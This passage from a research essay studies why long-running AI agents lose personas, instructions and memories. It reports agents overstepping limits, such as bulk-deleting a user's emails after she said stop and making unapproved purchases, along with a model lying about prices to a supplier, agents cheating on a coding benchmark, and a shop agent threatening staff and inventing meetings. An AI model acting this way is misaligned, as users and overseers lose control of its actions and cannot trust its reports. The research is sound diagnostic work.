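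Tansy's week is nearly all practical, so Tansy should mostly fall back on its trained default. The owner would see fewer phrases typical of a seed shop and more typical of a general assistant. A promise to come round with the van is harder to explain, because nothing in Holt's emails invites Tansy to reflect on its nature. The blazer and red tie are hard to explain for the same reason, since they appeared during the work of selling snacks. Marks and colleagues can explain why the invented self was human, but not why it appeared when it did.

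The over-limit order also fits this view poorly, because the default assistant follows instructions too. In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' tests, models without a persona generally followed instructions better than models with one. An agent could stop sounding like Tansy and still respect the £200 limit. The danger is greater in roles that require holding back. Luz de Araujo and colleagues give the example of a tutor who should ask questions but slips into giving answers. A clerk who must wait for Ruth's approval while a good offer runs out is in much the same position.

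An experiment could test this by giving the same model the same spending limit with and without the clerk's persona. If falling back to the default causes the overspending, Tansy should overspend less than the plain assistant at the start of the week and about as much by the end. If both overspend at the same rate from the start, losing the persona is not the cause.

Such a test would have to keep the system prompt in place throughout, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues did. An agent can also revert to its default simply because the harness lost the prompt when resuming a session, and *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines such cases.

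## The view that the surrounding software causes the confusion

In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul was running on Claude Opus 4.5 in a customized version of the OpenClaw harness, and its user talked to it through the chat service Discord. After a series of scheduled turns, the user sent an ordinary greeting. The agent replied on Discord, but it referred to Paul in the third person, as if Paul were someone else, and denied having direct access to Discord. When the user answered "I'm reading you on Discord, mate", the agent went back to talking as Paul.

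On the software view, a model can behave this way while reading its input correctly, because the harness has left something out.

### Reconstructing the incident

The first suspected cause was the scheduled turns, since a long series of requests to check for work, each answered with a code word, might have led the model to drop the persona. David Fraile Navarro tested this theory in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, using the same version of the model and a backup of the whole session, Paul's persona files and the harness code from the time of the incident. With Paul's description in the system prompt throughout, the failure did not occur in any of 46 attempts, even when the model received the original conversation word for word. That result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, but repetition alone was clearly a poor explanation.

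The harness code contained a better explanation. The command that started a session added Paul's description to the system prompt, but the command that resumed one did not, and nothing stored the description between calls. To confirm this, Fraile Navarro logged what the software sent in a two-turn session. The system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second. The missing 17,176 characters were exactly the sections the harness had added, including the persona and the instructions for scheduled turns. The conversation history was intact.

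The replays had failed to reproduce the incident because they included a prompt that the real agent stopped receiving after its first turn. A harness with this fault would lose Tansy's £200 limit in the same way.

### With and without the prompt

The main experiment gave agents 1, 3, 7 or 15 scheduled turns before the greeting. Some agents received the persona on every turn and others only on the first, as in the incident. A reply counted as a failure if it contained the code word, showed that the agent didn't recognize the Discord conversation, or treated Paul as someone else. The agents failed in 37 of 40 sessions without the persona prompt and in none of the 20 sessions with it.

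| Scheduled turns, no persona prompt | Any failure | Treated Paul as someone else | Sent only the code word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 7 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

(The categories overlap.)

The failure rate did not rise with the number of scheduled turns, but this is weak evidence against a gradual build-up, because all ten sessions failed after just one and the rate could go no higher. The sessions that kept the prompt are better evidence, because even 15 scheduled turns did not make them fail. The form of the failure did change. After one scheduled turn, half the agents sent only the code word, while after 15 they all wrote proper sentences about Paul as another party.

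Losing the prompt was not enough to cause the failure. When a human exchange full of references to Paul's identity came before the first turn without the prompt, none of 20 agents treated Paul as someone else. This may be why the real Paul seemed normal for a while, although its persona prompt had been missing since the second turn. However, the scheduled turns both came from a timer and said little about who the agent was, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered. A scheduled message that addressed the agent as Paul and recalled its work might have protected the persona just as well.

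Restoring the prompt prevented the failure in 10 of 10 sessions, and in another 10 of 10 when the restored prompt no longer named Discord as the channel. In five conversations, the agent treated Paul as someone else on a turn without the prompt, then spoke as Paul again on the next turn, when the prompt was back.

### Talking normally as someone else

The user's correction was much less reliable. When Fraile Navarro gave the 37 failed sessions the same reply about reading the agent on Discord, only 13 returned to normal conversation. More often, the agent mistook the correction for part of a conversation between the user and Paul, and replied that it was "not for me".

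Most of the agents that recovered still did not identify as Paul. When the user asked "who am I talking to right now?" in a further set of sessions, only 1 of 18 recovered agents answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 that had kept the prompt. Agents with the prompt tended to mention both identities, describing themselves as Paul with Opus 4.5 "under the hood", and the people and models scoring these answers could disagree about whether they counted. Fraile Navarro rewrote the rules afterwards to score answers by which identity the agent meant by "I". The original rules gave 0 of 18 and 15 of 17, so the revision barely affects the conclusion.

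Another test left Paul's name out of the greeting. None of the ten agents without the prompt appeared confused, but all ten said they were Claude when asked. The name in the original greeting had revealed a change of identity that had already happened.

Fraile Navarro describes this as the difference between a *represented* identity and an *enacted* one. Paul is represented as long as the context contains information about him, and enacted only when the agent means Paul by "I". An agent could answer every question about Paul's job correctly and still be speaking as Claude. To detect this, the user has to ask who is speaking.

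The paper links Claude's reappearance to the trained default. That is plausible, but the agents still had the harness's own 27,000-character (approximately) system prompt, which could also have suggested an identity. The experiments also cover only one model and one harness.

The harness's message filter hid some of the evidence. It removed the code word from the beginning and end of each reply and dropped the reply if nothing was left. This usefully spares users a message at every wake-up when nothing has happened. But it would have deleted 9 of the 37 failed replies, so the user would have seen an agent that ignored a greeting. It would also have removed the code word from the end of 19 of the other 28, leaving fluent talk about Paul without the one word that linked the problem to scheduled turns.

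Three months after the incident, someone independently reported the same fault in OpenClaw. The developers fixed it by sending the persona on every turn by default, but kept the old behavior as an option. Users of Claude Code and a harness called Pi have reported similar losses when resuming a session.

### Reasoning deleted on every turn

The Claude Code bug of March 2026 removed an agent's reasoning but not its instructions. According to the full postmortem that Willison quoted, Anthropic caches recently sent text, which makes the next request faster and cheaper, but the cache expires when a session is idle. A user who returned after more than an hour would have to pay for Claude to process the whole history again, so Anthropic decided to shorten that history first by deleting reasoning.

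Because of the bug, every later request also made Anthropic's servers keep only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions, and users reported odd tool choices.

An agent that has lost its reasoning might also be more likely to mistake its own words for a user's, but Anthropic's account includes no such case.

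The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and trials by Anthropic's own staff. None of them caught the bug, mainly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated changes also made the bug harder to find. One was an experiment with message queues that ran only inside Anthropic, and the other was a new way of displaying reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

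User complaints were also hard to interpret. Earlier in March, Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning, and in mid-April it told the model to write less, which made its code worse. Each change reached different users at different times, and together they looked like a general decline in the model.

Someone outside the company might also have blamed the length of the conversations, since a session that a user leaves and comes back to is likely to be long. This bug would probably not have affected Tansy, because a timer wakes it every half hour and its session would never sit idle long enough to trigger it.

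### Instructions lost in compaction

Compaction can delete an instruction even when the software has no bugs. The best-known case happened on February 23, 2026, to Summer Yue, who directs research on superintelligence alignment and safety at Meta (Fortune, 2026). She had asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails in bulk. She wrote "Do not do that" and then "STOP OPENCLAW" from her phone, but the agent continued, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

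In her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction.

Her explanation is probably right, but it isn't based on an analysis of a published log. She had tried beforehand to delete every instruction that told the agent to be proactive and thought she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent kept deleting emails after she told it to stop. The harness may have held her messages until the running task finished, or the model may have received them and continued anyway.

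In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation with a simulated inbox. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b had to suggest deletions and wait for permission before making them. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it into a summary, and a scripted user then sent a message such as "continue". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary lost the rule (37%) and 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%).

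Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have continued because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the user had only asked for suggestions, but the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails.

Stronger models have this problem too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs without seeing their code. The first message contained three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write something original. The summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but the first summary lost an average of 0.92 rules, and by the tenth compaction 1.93 were missing. An omitted rule can't easily return, because each summary draws on the previous one.

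Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary and never left out all three, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73. Compacting earlier or later barely affected the task scores of the two models with the longest context windows, so a company that watched only those scores would not have noticed the missing rules. The missing rules don't explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

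Salle and colleagues suspect that models write down what they need to continue the task, whereas they need a prohibition only to continue it correctly. This fits their data from 44 real coding sessions with users, in which summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover what it was building from its files, but an instruction such as "don't touch the payment code" may exist only in the conversation. An agent that has lost such an instruction may sound the same as before, since compaction barely changed the manner of the agents that Ding and colleagues studied.

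As a simple remedy, Wang and colleagues had a small model copy any standing instructions from each user message into a separate list, which the harness attached to every summary. The list kept over 90% of the instructions, while the summaries they tested kept 17% on average. This method depends on accurate tags, though. If a harness tags timer messages as user messages, text from the timer could end up on the list of the user's instructions.

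### The same wrong answer, different repairs

Over months of use, an agent's memory can fail in more ways than losing an instruction. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) tested ten memory systems in 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions each. The models' weights stayed the same within a run, but the stored memories kept changing. The study describes four resulting problems, which Tansy's records can illustrate. Repeated rewriting can drop Holt's price, or other growers' prices can crowd it out. Tansy can keep quoting the old price after Holt raises it. If the shop switches to a new model, that model can lose the price while reorganizing the notes.

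In each case Tansy might give Ruth the same wrong figure. To find out where the error arose, Zhu and colleagues asked each question under up to three conditions. The agent first used its own memory and its own search. Then it received the right entries from its own memory, and finally the right passages from the original history. In the last two conditions, it also got the competing facts and had to choose between them. An invented example with two agents shows how this works:

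| What the agent receives | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Results of its own search | 50% correct | 50% correct |
| The right entries from its own memory | 90% correct | 55% correct |
| The right passages from the original history | 95% correct | 95% correct |

Agents A and B are both right half the time. Agent A gains 40 percentage points when someone else does the searching, so its memory is good and its search needs repair. Agent B gains 40 points only when it gets the original history, so the problem is in what it wrote down. The last 5 points are errors in using information that was already in the agent's context.

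A better model improves only the steps that the model itself carries out. One system stored the whole history and searched it for relevant passages. It lost no facts, but between session 8 and session 50 its accuracy on simple facts fell by 37 points, as similar entries accumulated. The drop was just as large with GPT-6 Luna as with the much older GPT-4o mini, because neither model controlled which passages the search returned. In another system, the model wrote and edited its own notes. By the end, GPT-4o mini's notes were missing 76% of the facts, while GPT-6 Luna's were missing only 9%.

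Changing the model can also cause memory loss. After a switch to a new Claude model, one memory system that rewrites its contents lost 64% more of its early facts than it did in a run without the switch. Systems that kept the original text lost almost nothing.

The questions in this study were mostly about names and numbers, and the instructions discouraged agents from saying they didn't know. The results are therefore better evidence about prior-statement errors than about confusion over who said what. The agents did worse when they needed a remembered fact to complete a task, such as writing an email to the user's gym, than when they were asked for it directly. They asked the user for the missing detail in only a minority of their wrong replies.

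### Whether software only exposes a weakness in the model

One might object that a faulty harness only exposes a weakness the model already had. Paul's history was full of evidence that the agent was Paul, and a person who loses their employment contract does not forget their own name. A model also writes the summaries that omit instructions.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tried to separate the two causes. In nine tasks, agents received a rule, such as a $100 limit on purchases, and later a request that would break it. None of the seven models broke a rule that was still in the context. After compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of cases. With GLM-5.1, an open model, a summary without the rule led to violations in 60% of cases, and adding the rule back to the same summary eliminated them. In *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five models acting on summaries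 took unauthorized actions in 0% of runs when the summaries kept such limits and in 87% when the summaries left them out.

Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows how often the acting model broke the rule in 15 attempts for each combination.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
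| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

The table shows that violations depend more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acts. Averaged over the acting models, violations range from 9% with GLM's summaries to 60% with DeepSeek's. Averaged over the summaries, they range from 29% when Claude acts to 55% when DeepSeek does. Chen concludes that only the model that wrote the summary matters, but these figures suggest that the acting model matters too, perhaps because some models are more cautious when they have no rule to follow.

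The harness still determines whether a rule has to pass through a summary. Chen put the same rule in different places before compaction. Violations did not increase when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved, but they rose by 50 percentage points when it was in a user's message and by 45 when it was in a memory entry. Moving the rule to the system message was enough to prevent the increase in the models tested, although a better model might have written a better summary.

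Training can't replace a missing rule that applies only to one shop. After compaction, Chen's agents still refused to disclose a customer's social security number, a kind of disclosure that models learn to avoid in training. But no model could know from its training that Tansy must not spend more than £200. The objection is more convincing in Paul's case, because the history contained the right identity and the agent stopped using it.

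Some harness faults give the model even less chance to get things right. For example, until Anthropic fixed the problem, Claude Code treated messages from scheduled tasks as keyboard input, so in one of its modes a timer could approve a pending action. A similar fault could also have caused some of the mix-ups Dwyer collected.

In Tansy's case, the £200 limit was still in the system prompt on Wednesday, and a summary below it included the words "go-ahead given". To see how much of the error came from the text, researchers could give the same input to stronger models and to people who know nothing about the shop. If most of them also place the order, the summary is the main problem. If most of them first ask who gave the go-ahead, the text contained enough warning, and Tansy's model should have asked too.

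## Does length bring on confusion, or what fills the context?

When an agent goes wrong late in a run, its context is longer than it was at the start and also contains different material. If length causes the confusion, failures should increase with the number of tokens, whatever those tokens contain. Failures caused by content should instead follow particular events, such as a misread email or an earlier mistake, whether these happen on the first day or the fiftieth.

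Averaging error rates over many runs can make the effect of earlier errors look like an effect of length. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of an error on each turn until its first error, and a 10% chance on every turn after that. By turn 100, about 63% of runs contain an error, so the average error rate is 0.37 × 1% + 0.63 × 10%, or 6.7%. The average rises almost sevenfold as the context grows, even though the length of the text has no effect on any turn.

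### Breakdowns in a simulated business

The best-known breakdowns come from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which gave agents $500 to run a simulated vending machine, charged them $2 a day, and left them to find suppliers by email, stock the machine and set prices. A typical run used about 25 million tokens, but the harness passed the model only the latest 30,000 at a time. Agents could save older information in notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more on average than the one person who tried the task, but every model had runs that collapsed.

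Most collapses began when the agent read an expected delivery date in a supplier's email and assumed on that morning that the goods had arrived, though they might come later in the day. Its attempt to restock the machine then failed. In one run, Sonnet decided to close the business, and when the daily fee kept leaving its account, it emailed the FBI to report a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku demanded a refund from a supplier who had in fact delivered, and shortened its deadlines from 30 days to one second. OpenAI's o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its tool calls in ordinary sentences instead of making them.

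In each case, the agent's later messages built on its own earlier ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash escaped a similar spiral and went back to selling snacks after it noticed the date on an email it had already read, even though its context had got no shorter.

Backlund and Petersson also tested the length explanation by comparing, across nine models, the average day sales stopped with the average day the 30,000-token memory filled up. The correlation was only 0.167, and Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full. They concluded that growing input could not be the only cause.

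This correlation is weak evidence because it depends on a single model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, although its memory took 111 days to fill. Without it, the correlation among the other eight models is 0.81. That does not prove that a full memory causes collapse, because a model that takes few steps per day will both fill its memory and stop selling later. Sonnet's long delay doesn't rule out length as a cause either. If a full memory raised the risk of collapse to 2% a day, the average wait would be 50 days.

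In another test, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory. The added length may have caused this, but so may the agent's old mistakes, since a larger memory keeps more of them in context. The transcripts are better evidence because they show what set off each collapse, but they don't show how often an agent received the same delivery email and handled it correctly.

### What remains of the breakdowns in late 2026

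Collapses like these have largely disappeared from the best models' runs. *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' successor to the original test, lasts a full simulated year and 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and it adds dishonest suppliers, delayed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with an average final balance of about $15,500. Andon Labs reports that the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse. In the original 2025 test, all models used their tools much less after about 120 days. Some of the improvement may come from the new test's better tools for notes and reminders.

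The final balance is only a rough guide to an agent's coherence. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, so an agent can stay coherent all year and still miss most of the available money. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7 and linked the drop to Anthropic's removal of some business training.

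Models still make smaller errors, such as misremembering prices, which they do "all the time" according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The company therefore counts a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. The first test is doubtful, because a model can have a fact in its context and still get it wrong. The second is much stronger. Before Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier what its last distributor had supposedly charged, it described in its reasoning how it was calculating the prices, which came to about 0.79 times what it had really paid.

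*AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report from 新智元, describes a different problem. Claude Fable 5.2 spent the simulated year wondering whether it was in a test, and came only 12th. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question. This was not confusion, because the suspicion was correct. An agent with the same suspicion in a real shop would be badly wrong about who was reading its emails.

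### Mistakes planted in a model's history

The vending transcripts suggest that an agent's mistakes lead to more mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing what was in a model's context without changing the number of turns. Each model had a list pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, it received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

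One error makes every later total wrong, so Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by the change from the previous total. If the total should have gone from 40 to 52 and the model's total went from 45 to 57, the turn counted as correct.

They then wrote the model's earlier answers themselves, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*, a model's tendency to continue in the manner of its own earlier output, including its errors. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely next words, since a text full of wrong sums will probably contain another.

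Larger models handled length better, but not errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history was correct. Their accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose.

Reasoning made the biggest difference. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were about as accurate at turn 100 when all the answers in their history were wrong as when they were all correct. Prompting other models to reason step by step did not have this effect, and prompting them to check their answers helped only partly. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the reasoning models to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Alternatively, the models may have treated each turn as new, because the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns and their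 new reasoning did not refer back to their old answers. Deleting earlier turns also helped models that did not reason, which supports the second explanation.

If the second explanation is right, removing an agent's old reasoning may stop mistakes from spreading, but it also removes the best evidence that "go ahead with Holt" was Tansy's own idea. An agent often can't ignore its earlier turns either, because they may hold the only record of what it ordered and promised.

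The experiment also doesn't show whether it matters that the errors were the model's own. All the planted answers appeared in the model's turns, and wrong totals in a tool's output might have done just as much damage.

### A wrong number that stays wrong

A single false value can also persist without any new mistake. In Serval's ledger test, Qwen3-8B had to number its answers as well as look for repeated codes. It never lost count in 8,000 lines when left undisturbed. Serval then changed the number in one of the model's earlier answers to be 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still 10 too high about 20 steps later. When the correct count appeared before every later message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

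A single correction was much less reliable. Serval gave the model the correct number once in each of 15 runs where irrelevant text had made it lose count. The count then stayed right until the end of the test in 4 runs and never became right again in 5. Tansy's false belief that Ruth approved the order might likewise survive one correction if the old note stays in the context.

The effect of the irrelevant text is evidence that its content, or its position just before each message, mattered more than the total length of the context. At step 100, the text added about 800 tokens to a context of roughly 5,900, and across 400 records the model lost count in every run. Without the text, the context reached the same size about 15 records later, but the model kept count to the end.

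It is less clear which feature of the text caused the errors. With a shorter block that listed codes the model had already seen, the model typically made its first counting error at step 18 instead of step 114. An early draft of the paper attributed this to the meaning of the added text, but Serval withdrew that conclusion after a list of invented codes in the same format caused errors about as quickly. The format alone may be enough to cause them.

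The model's ability to recognize repeated codes followed a different pattern. Serval looked only at steps with no earlier mistake of any kind in the history, and the error rate still rose from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385 late in the run. These are very few errors, but self-conditioning can't explain the rise because the history contained no mistakes. The longer text or the growing number of codes to remember could explain it.

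The same question arises in research on *goal drift*, in which an agent gradually starts pursuing something other than its assigned goal. Arike and colleagues (2025), whom Serval cites, found that agents drift from their goals under pressure from competing objectives. This pressure is part of the content, but a longer run exposes the agent to it for longer. Arike and colleagues measured drift over whole episodes, whereas a step-by-step score like Serval's could show whether drift begins with a particular event.

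### Agents that talk to each other

When two agents talk to each other, each one's output becomes the other's input, and there may be nobody to interrupt. *Project Vend* (2025) describes an example from the second phase of Anthropic's experiment with a shop run by Claude. Anthropic gave the shopkeeper agent, Claudius, a manager agent called Seymour Cash, and the two discussed business in their own chat channel. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the pair had talked all night and ended up discussing "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Cash celebrated that the shop had gone from nothing to $527 and an "infinite pipeline" on four continents in 12 hours and 47 minutes. Claudius repeated the phrases in capitals and added an "ultimate final confirmation".

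An all-night conversation is also long, so this example can't separate the effect of length from the effect of what fills the context. But Anthropic eventually dealt with the problem through firmer prompting, which suggests that the agents could have long conversations without it. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks this is why they shared so many blind spots. Cash was supposed to impose discipline, but it approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. A third agent, which designed merchandise, worked better, which Anthropic attributes partly to the clear separation between its job and Claudius's.

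One of Claudius's mix-ups followed a suggestion made during a vote on the manager's name. A member of staff proposed "Big Mihir", after a colleague called Mihir. Claudius then announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to step in.

Luo and Laban (2026) studied such changes of role under more controlled conditions in *SPASM*. One agent played a client with a problem, and the other played the person the client talks to. They looked for *echoing*, in which an agent drops its own role and starts to speak like its partner. In one conversation, the client said in its first message that it was overwhelmed by financial planning, and in its second it asked whether its partner had thought about creating a budget. Ten messages later, it was offering its partner emotional support, and the partner thanked it. The first error came in the client's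 second message, too early for a long context to have caused it.

Luo and Laban propose three causes that could work together. First, role tags that are right for one agent can be wrong for the other, so an agent may take its partner's words for its own. Second, both models were trained to be helpful assistants, so the one playing the client tends to go back to giving advice. Third, each slip enters the other agent's context, where it begins to look like the normal way to talk.

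The repair changes the tags but keeps the words and their order the same. The harness stores who said each line, then relabels the conversation for each agent, marking that agent's lines as SELF and the other agent's as PARTNER. The table shows how many conversations people judged to contain echoing before the repair.

| Client's model | Partner: GPT-4o-mini | Partner: DeepSeek-V3.2 | Partner: Qwen-Plus |
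|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

With the repair, people found no echoing in any of the nine pairings, although an AI judge still flagged 3% to 24% of the conversations. The repair barely changes the length of the text, so length can't explain the improvement. The tags can't be the whole cause of the echoing, because with the same tagging method one pairing echoed in 82% of conversations and another in 9%. Two copies of the same model echoed in 47% of conversations on average, compared with 33% for mixed pairs. This may be because similar agents reinforce each other, but Qwen-Plus echoed less with itself than with DeepSeek-V3.2.

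The repair did much less to preserve the client's persona. Luo and Laban repeatedly asked the client about its values, its motives and how it handled stress, and measured how far its answers drifted from those it gave at the start. The repair reduced this drift by only 0.006 to 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 2. Correct tags seem to prevent confusion over which agent has which role, but the persona still seems to fade for other reasons.

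### Varying length and content separately

Chroma's tests show that extra text alone can reduce accuracy, but length is a poor guide to when an agent will become confused. Paul's agents failed after a single scheduled turn when the persona prompt was missing, and one of the Claude models that Ding and colleagues studied changed its manner after one step of coding. The experiments with planted errors used at most a few hundred short turns, so they can't rule out a larger effect of length at half a million tokens.

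If length is the main cause of confusion, compaction should make an agent more reliable. But if the cause is a mistake in the text, compaction may make things worse by keeping the mistake in the summary and deleting the messages that would expose it, as happened with Tansy's "go-ahead given".

Researchers could separate the causes by replaying Tansy's Wednesday morning from four versions of its record. Two would be short and two long, and one of each length would contain mistakes about who approved earlier orders. Tansy would then answer one question with a known answer, such as whether Ruth had approved the £260. The error rates below are invented to show what each explanation predicts.

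| Tansy's record | Only length matters | Only content matters | Length makes mistakes more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no mistakes | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Long, no mistakes | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Short, with mistakes | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Long, with mistakes | 10% | 10% | 30% |

The extra text should be real shop work that someone has checked for errors, because blank filler would change the content as well as the length. It should go near the beginning, so that the planted mistakes are as far from the question in the long record as in the short one. Researchers would also have to decide whether to match the number of mistakes or their proportion. Three mistakes make up a tenth of a 30-message record but a thousandth of a 3,000-message one, so researchers would need two versions of the long record, one with three mistakes and one with 300.

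About 430 replays of each version would usually be enough to tell an error rate of 5% from one of 10%. A further set of replays could put the same false statements under the tool tag instead of in Tansy's own turns. If they did equal harm in both places, the problem would be false information in general, but more harm in Tansy's own turns would be evidence of self-conditioning.

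## Do agents forget what happened, or invent it?

In the simulated vending business, most collapses began with a real email that the agent misread, but the strangest episode of Project Vend began with a conversation that never took place. On the afternoon of March 31, 2025, Claudius, which then ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, described discussing restocking plans with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shop.

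When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". Overnight, according to Anthropic, it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons, to sign the original contract. It then began to write as if it were human, and in the morning it made its promise to deliver orders in a blazer and red tie. When staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

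After Claudius noticed that it was April Fool's Day, its notes described a meeting where security supposedly told it that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was human. That meeting never happened either. Claudius gave the staff this explanation and went back to running the shop.

Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. Parts of the setup were misleading, since the instructions mentioned email but the messages went through Slack. But the system prompt called Claudius "a digital agent" and explained that people at Andon Labs could do physical work for it. The full history was too long for the context window, so Claudius depended on notes, and it may well have lost the record of some real exchange about restocking. A lost record would explain why an agent doesn't know what happened, but not why it supplies a name and an address instead of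 saying that it doesn't know.

### False memories after brain injury

Some people with brain injuries do much the same. Doctors have distinguished two forms of confabulation since at least 1901, according to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*. Michael Kopelman named them in 1987 as *provoked* confabulation, which answers a question, and *spontaneous* confabulation, which comes without prompting.

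*Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, who has memory problems after damage to the front of his brain. When asked how long he had been married, he said four months, though it had been 30 years. When asked how he could have four children after four months, he said they were adopted, which was also false. Henry sincerely offered the second story to defend the first. Claudius's story about meeting with security has the same structure, because it explains a day of false claims with another false claim.

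One of the two leading explanations of such cases, from Asaf Gilboa and Morris Moscovitch, is faulty retrieval. To remember an event, a person has to search memory for it and then check what the search brings up. If both steps are impaired, a wrong answer can pass as a memory. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* links this account mainly to provoked confabulations, which arise when someone with a deficient memory tries to recall something.

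*Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) proposes instead that these patients can't tell whether a memory relates to the present. One of them, a retired psychiatrist in hospital after a burst aneurysm, was convinced she worked there and kept leaving therapy sessions to see her patients.

Schnider's team developed a test for this. People look at a long series of pictures and say when one repeats. In the first run, any picture that looks familiar must be a repeat. The second run uses the same pictures, so they all look familiar, and people have to sense whether they have already seen each one in this run. Healthy people do this easily. Patients who confuse reality report more false repeats from run to run, even with a break of 30 to 60 minutes in between. Individual patients stopped confabulating as they regained the ability to do the task.

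Patients with severe memory loss who didn't confabulate had no such trouble with the second run. How much patients could still store was unrelated to whether they confused memories with the present, so a memory gap alone doesn't produce a confabulation. The same seems true of models. In Chroma's tests, Claude models that failed to find an answer in a long chat history often declined to answer.

Schnider's account fits an agent that mistakes an old note for a current one, for example if Tansy restarts a job it finished last week. OpenClaw's standing instruction not to repeat old tasks from earlier chats is a written substitute for the missing filter. The account fits Claudius less well. The false ideas of Schnider's patients can mostly be traced to real experiences, usually habits, but Claudius had never signed a contract in person or worn a blazer. One could stretch the theory to cover Claudius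 by counting the model's training text as its past, though nobody has tested this guess. That text surely mentions the Simpsons' address and many salesmen in ties, and the model may have failed to separate what it had learned in training from what had happened in the shop.

### Reasons for choices nobody made

Healthy people also give false accounts of themselves, especially of why they did something. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. When explaining their choices, they cited differences between the stockings and never mentioned position.

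In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they didn't notice, many confidently justified a choice they had not made, an effect known as *choice blindness*.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with text. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and then explained their choices. Four times, each person saw the answer they had rejected under a heading that said they had selected it. They caught 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people caught none. One participant had chosen an answer about why people call Lucifer the morning star. Shown the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". However, 40%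 of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some justifications matched the original choice even though the person had not objected, so people may have noticed some swaps without saying so.

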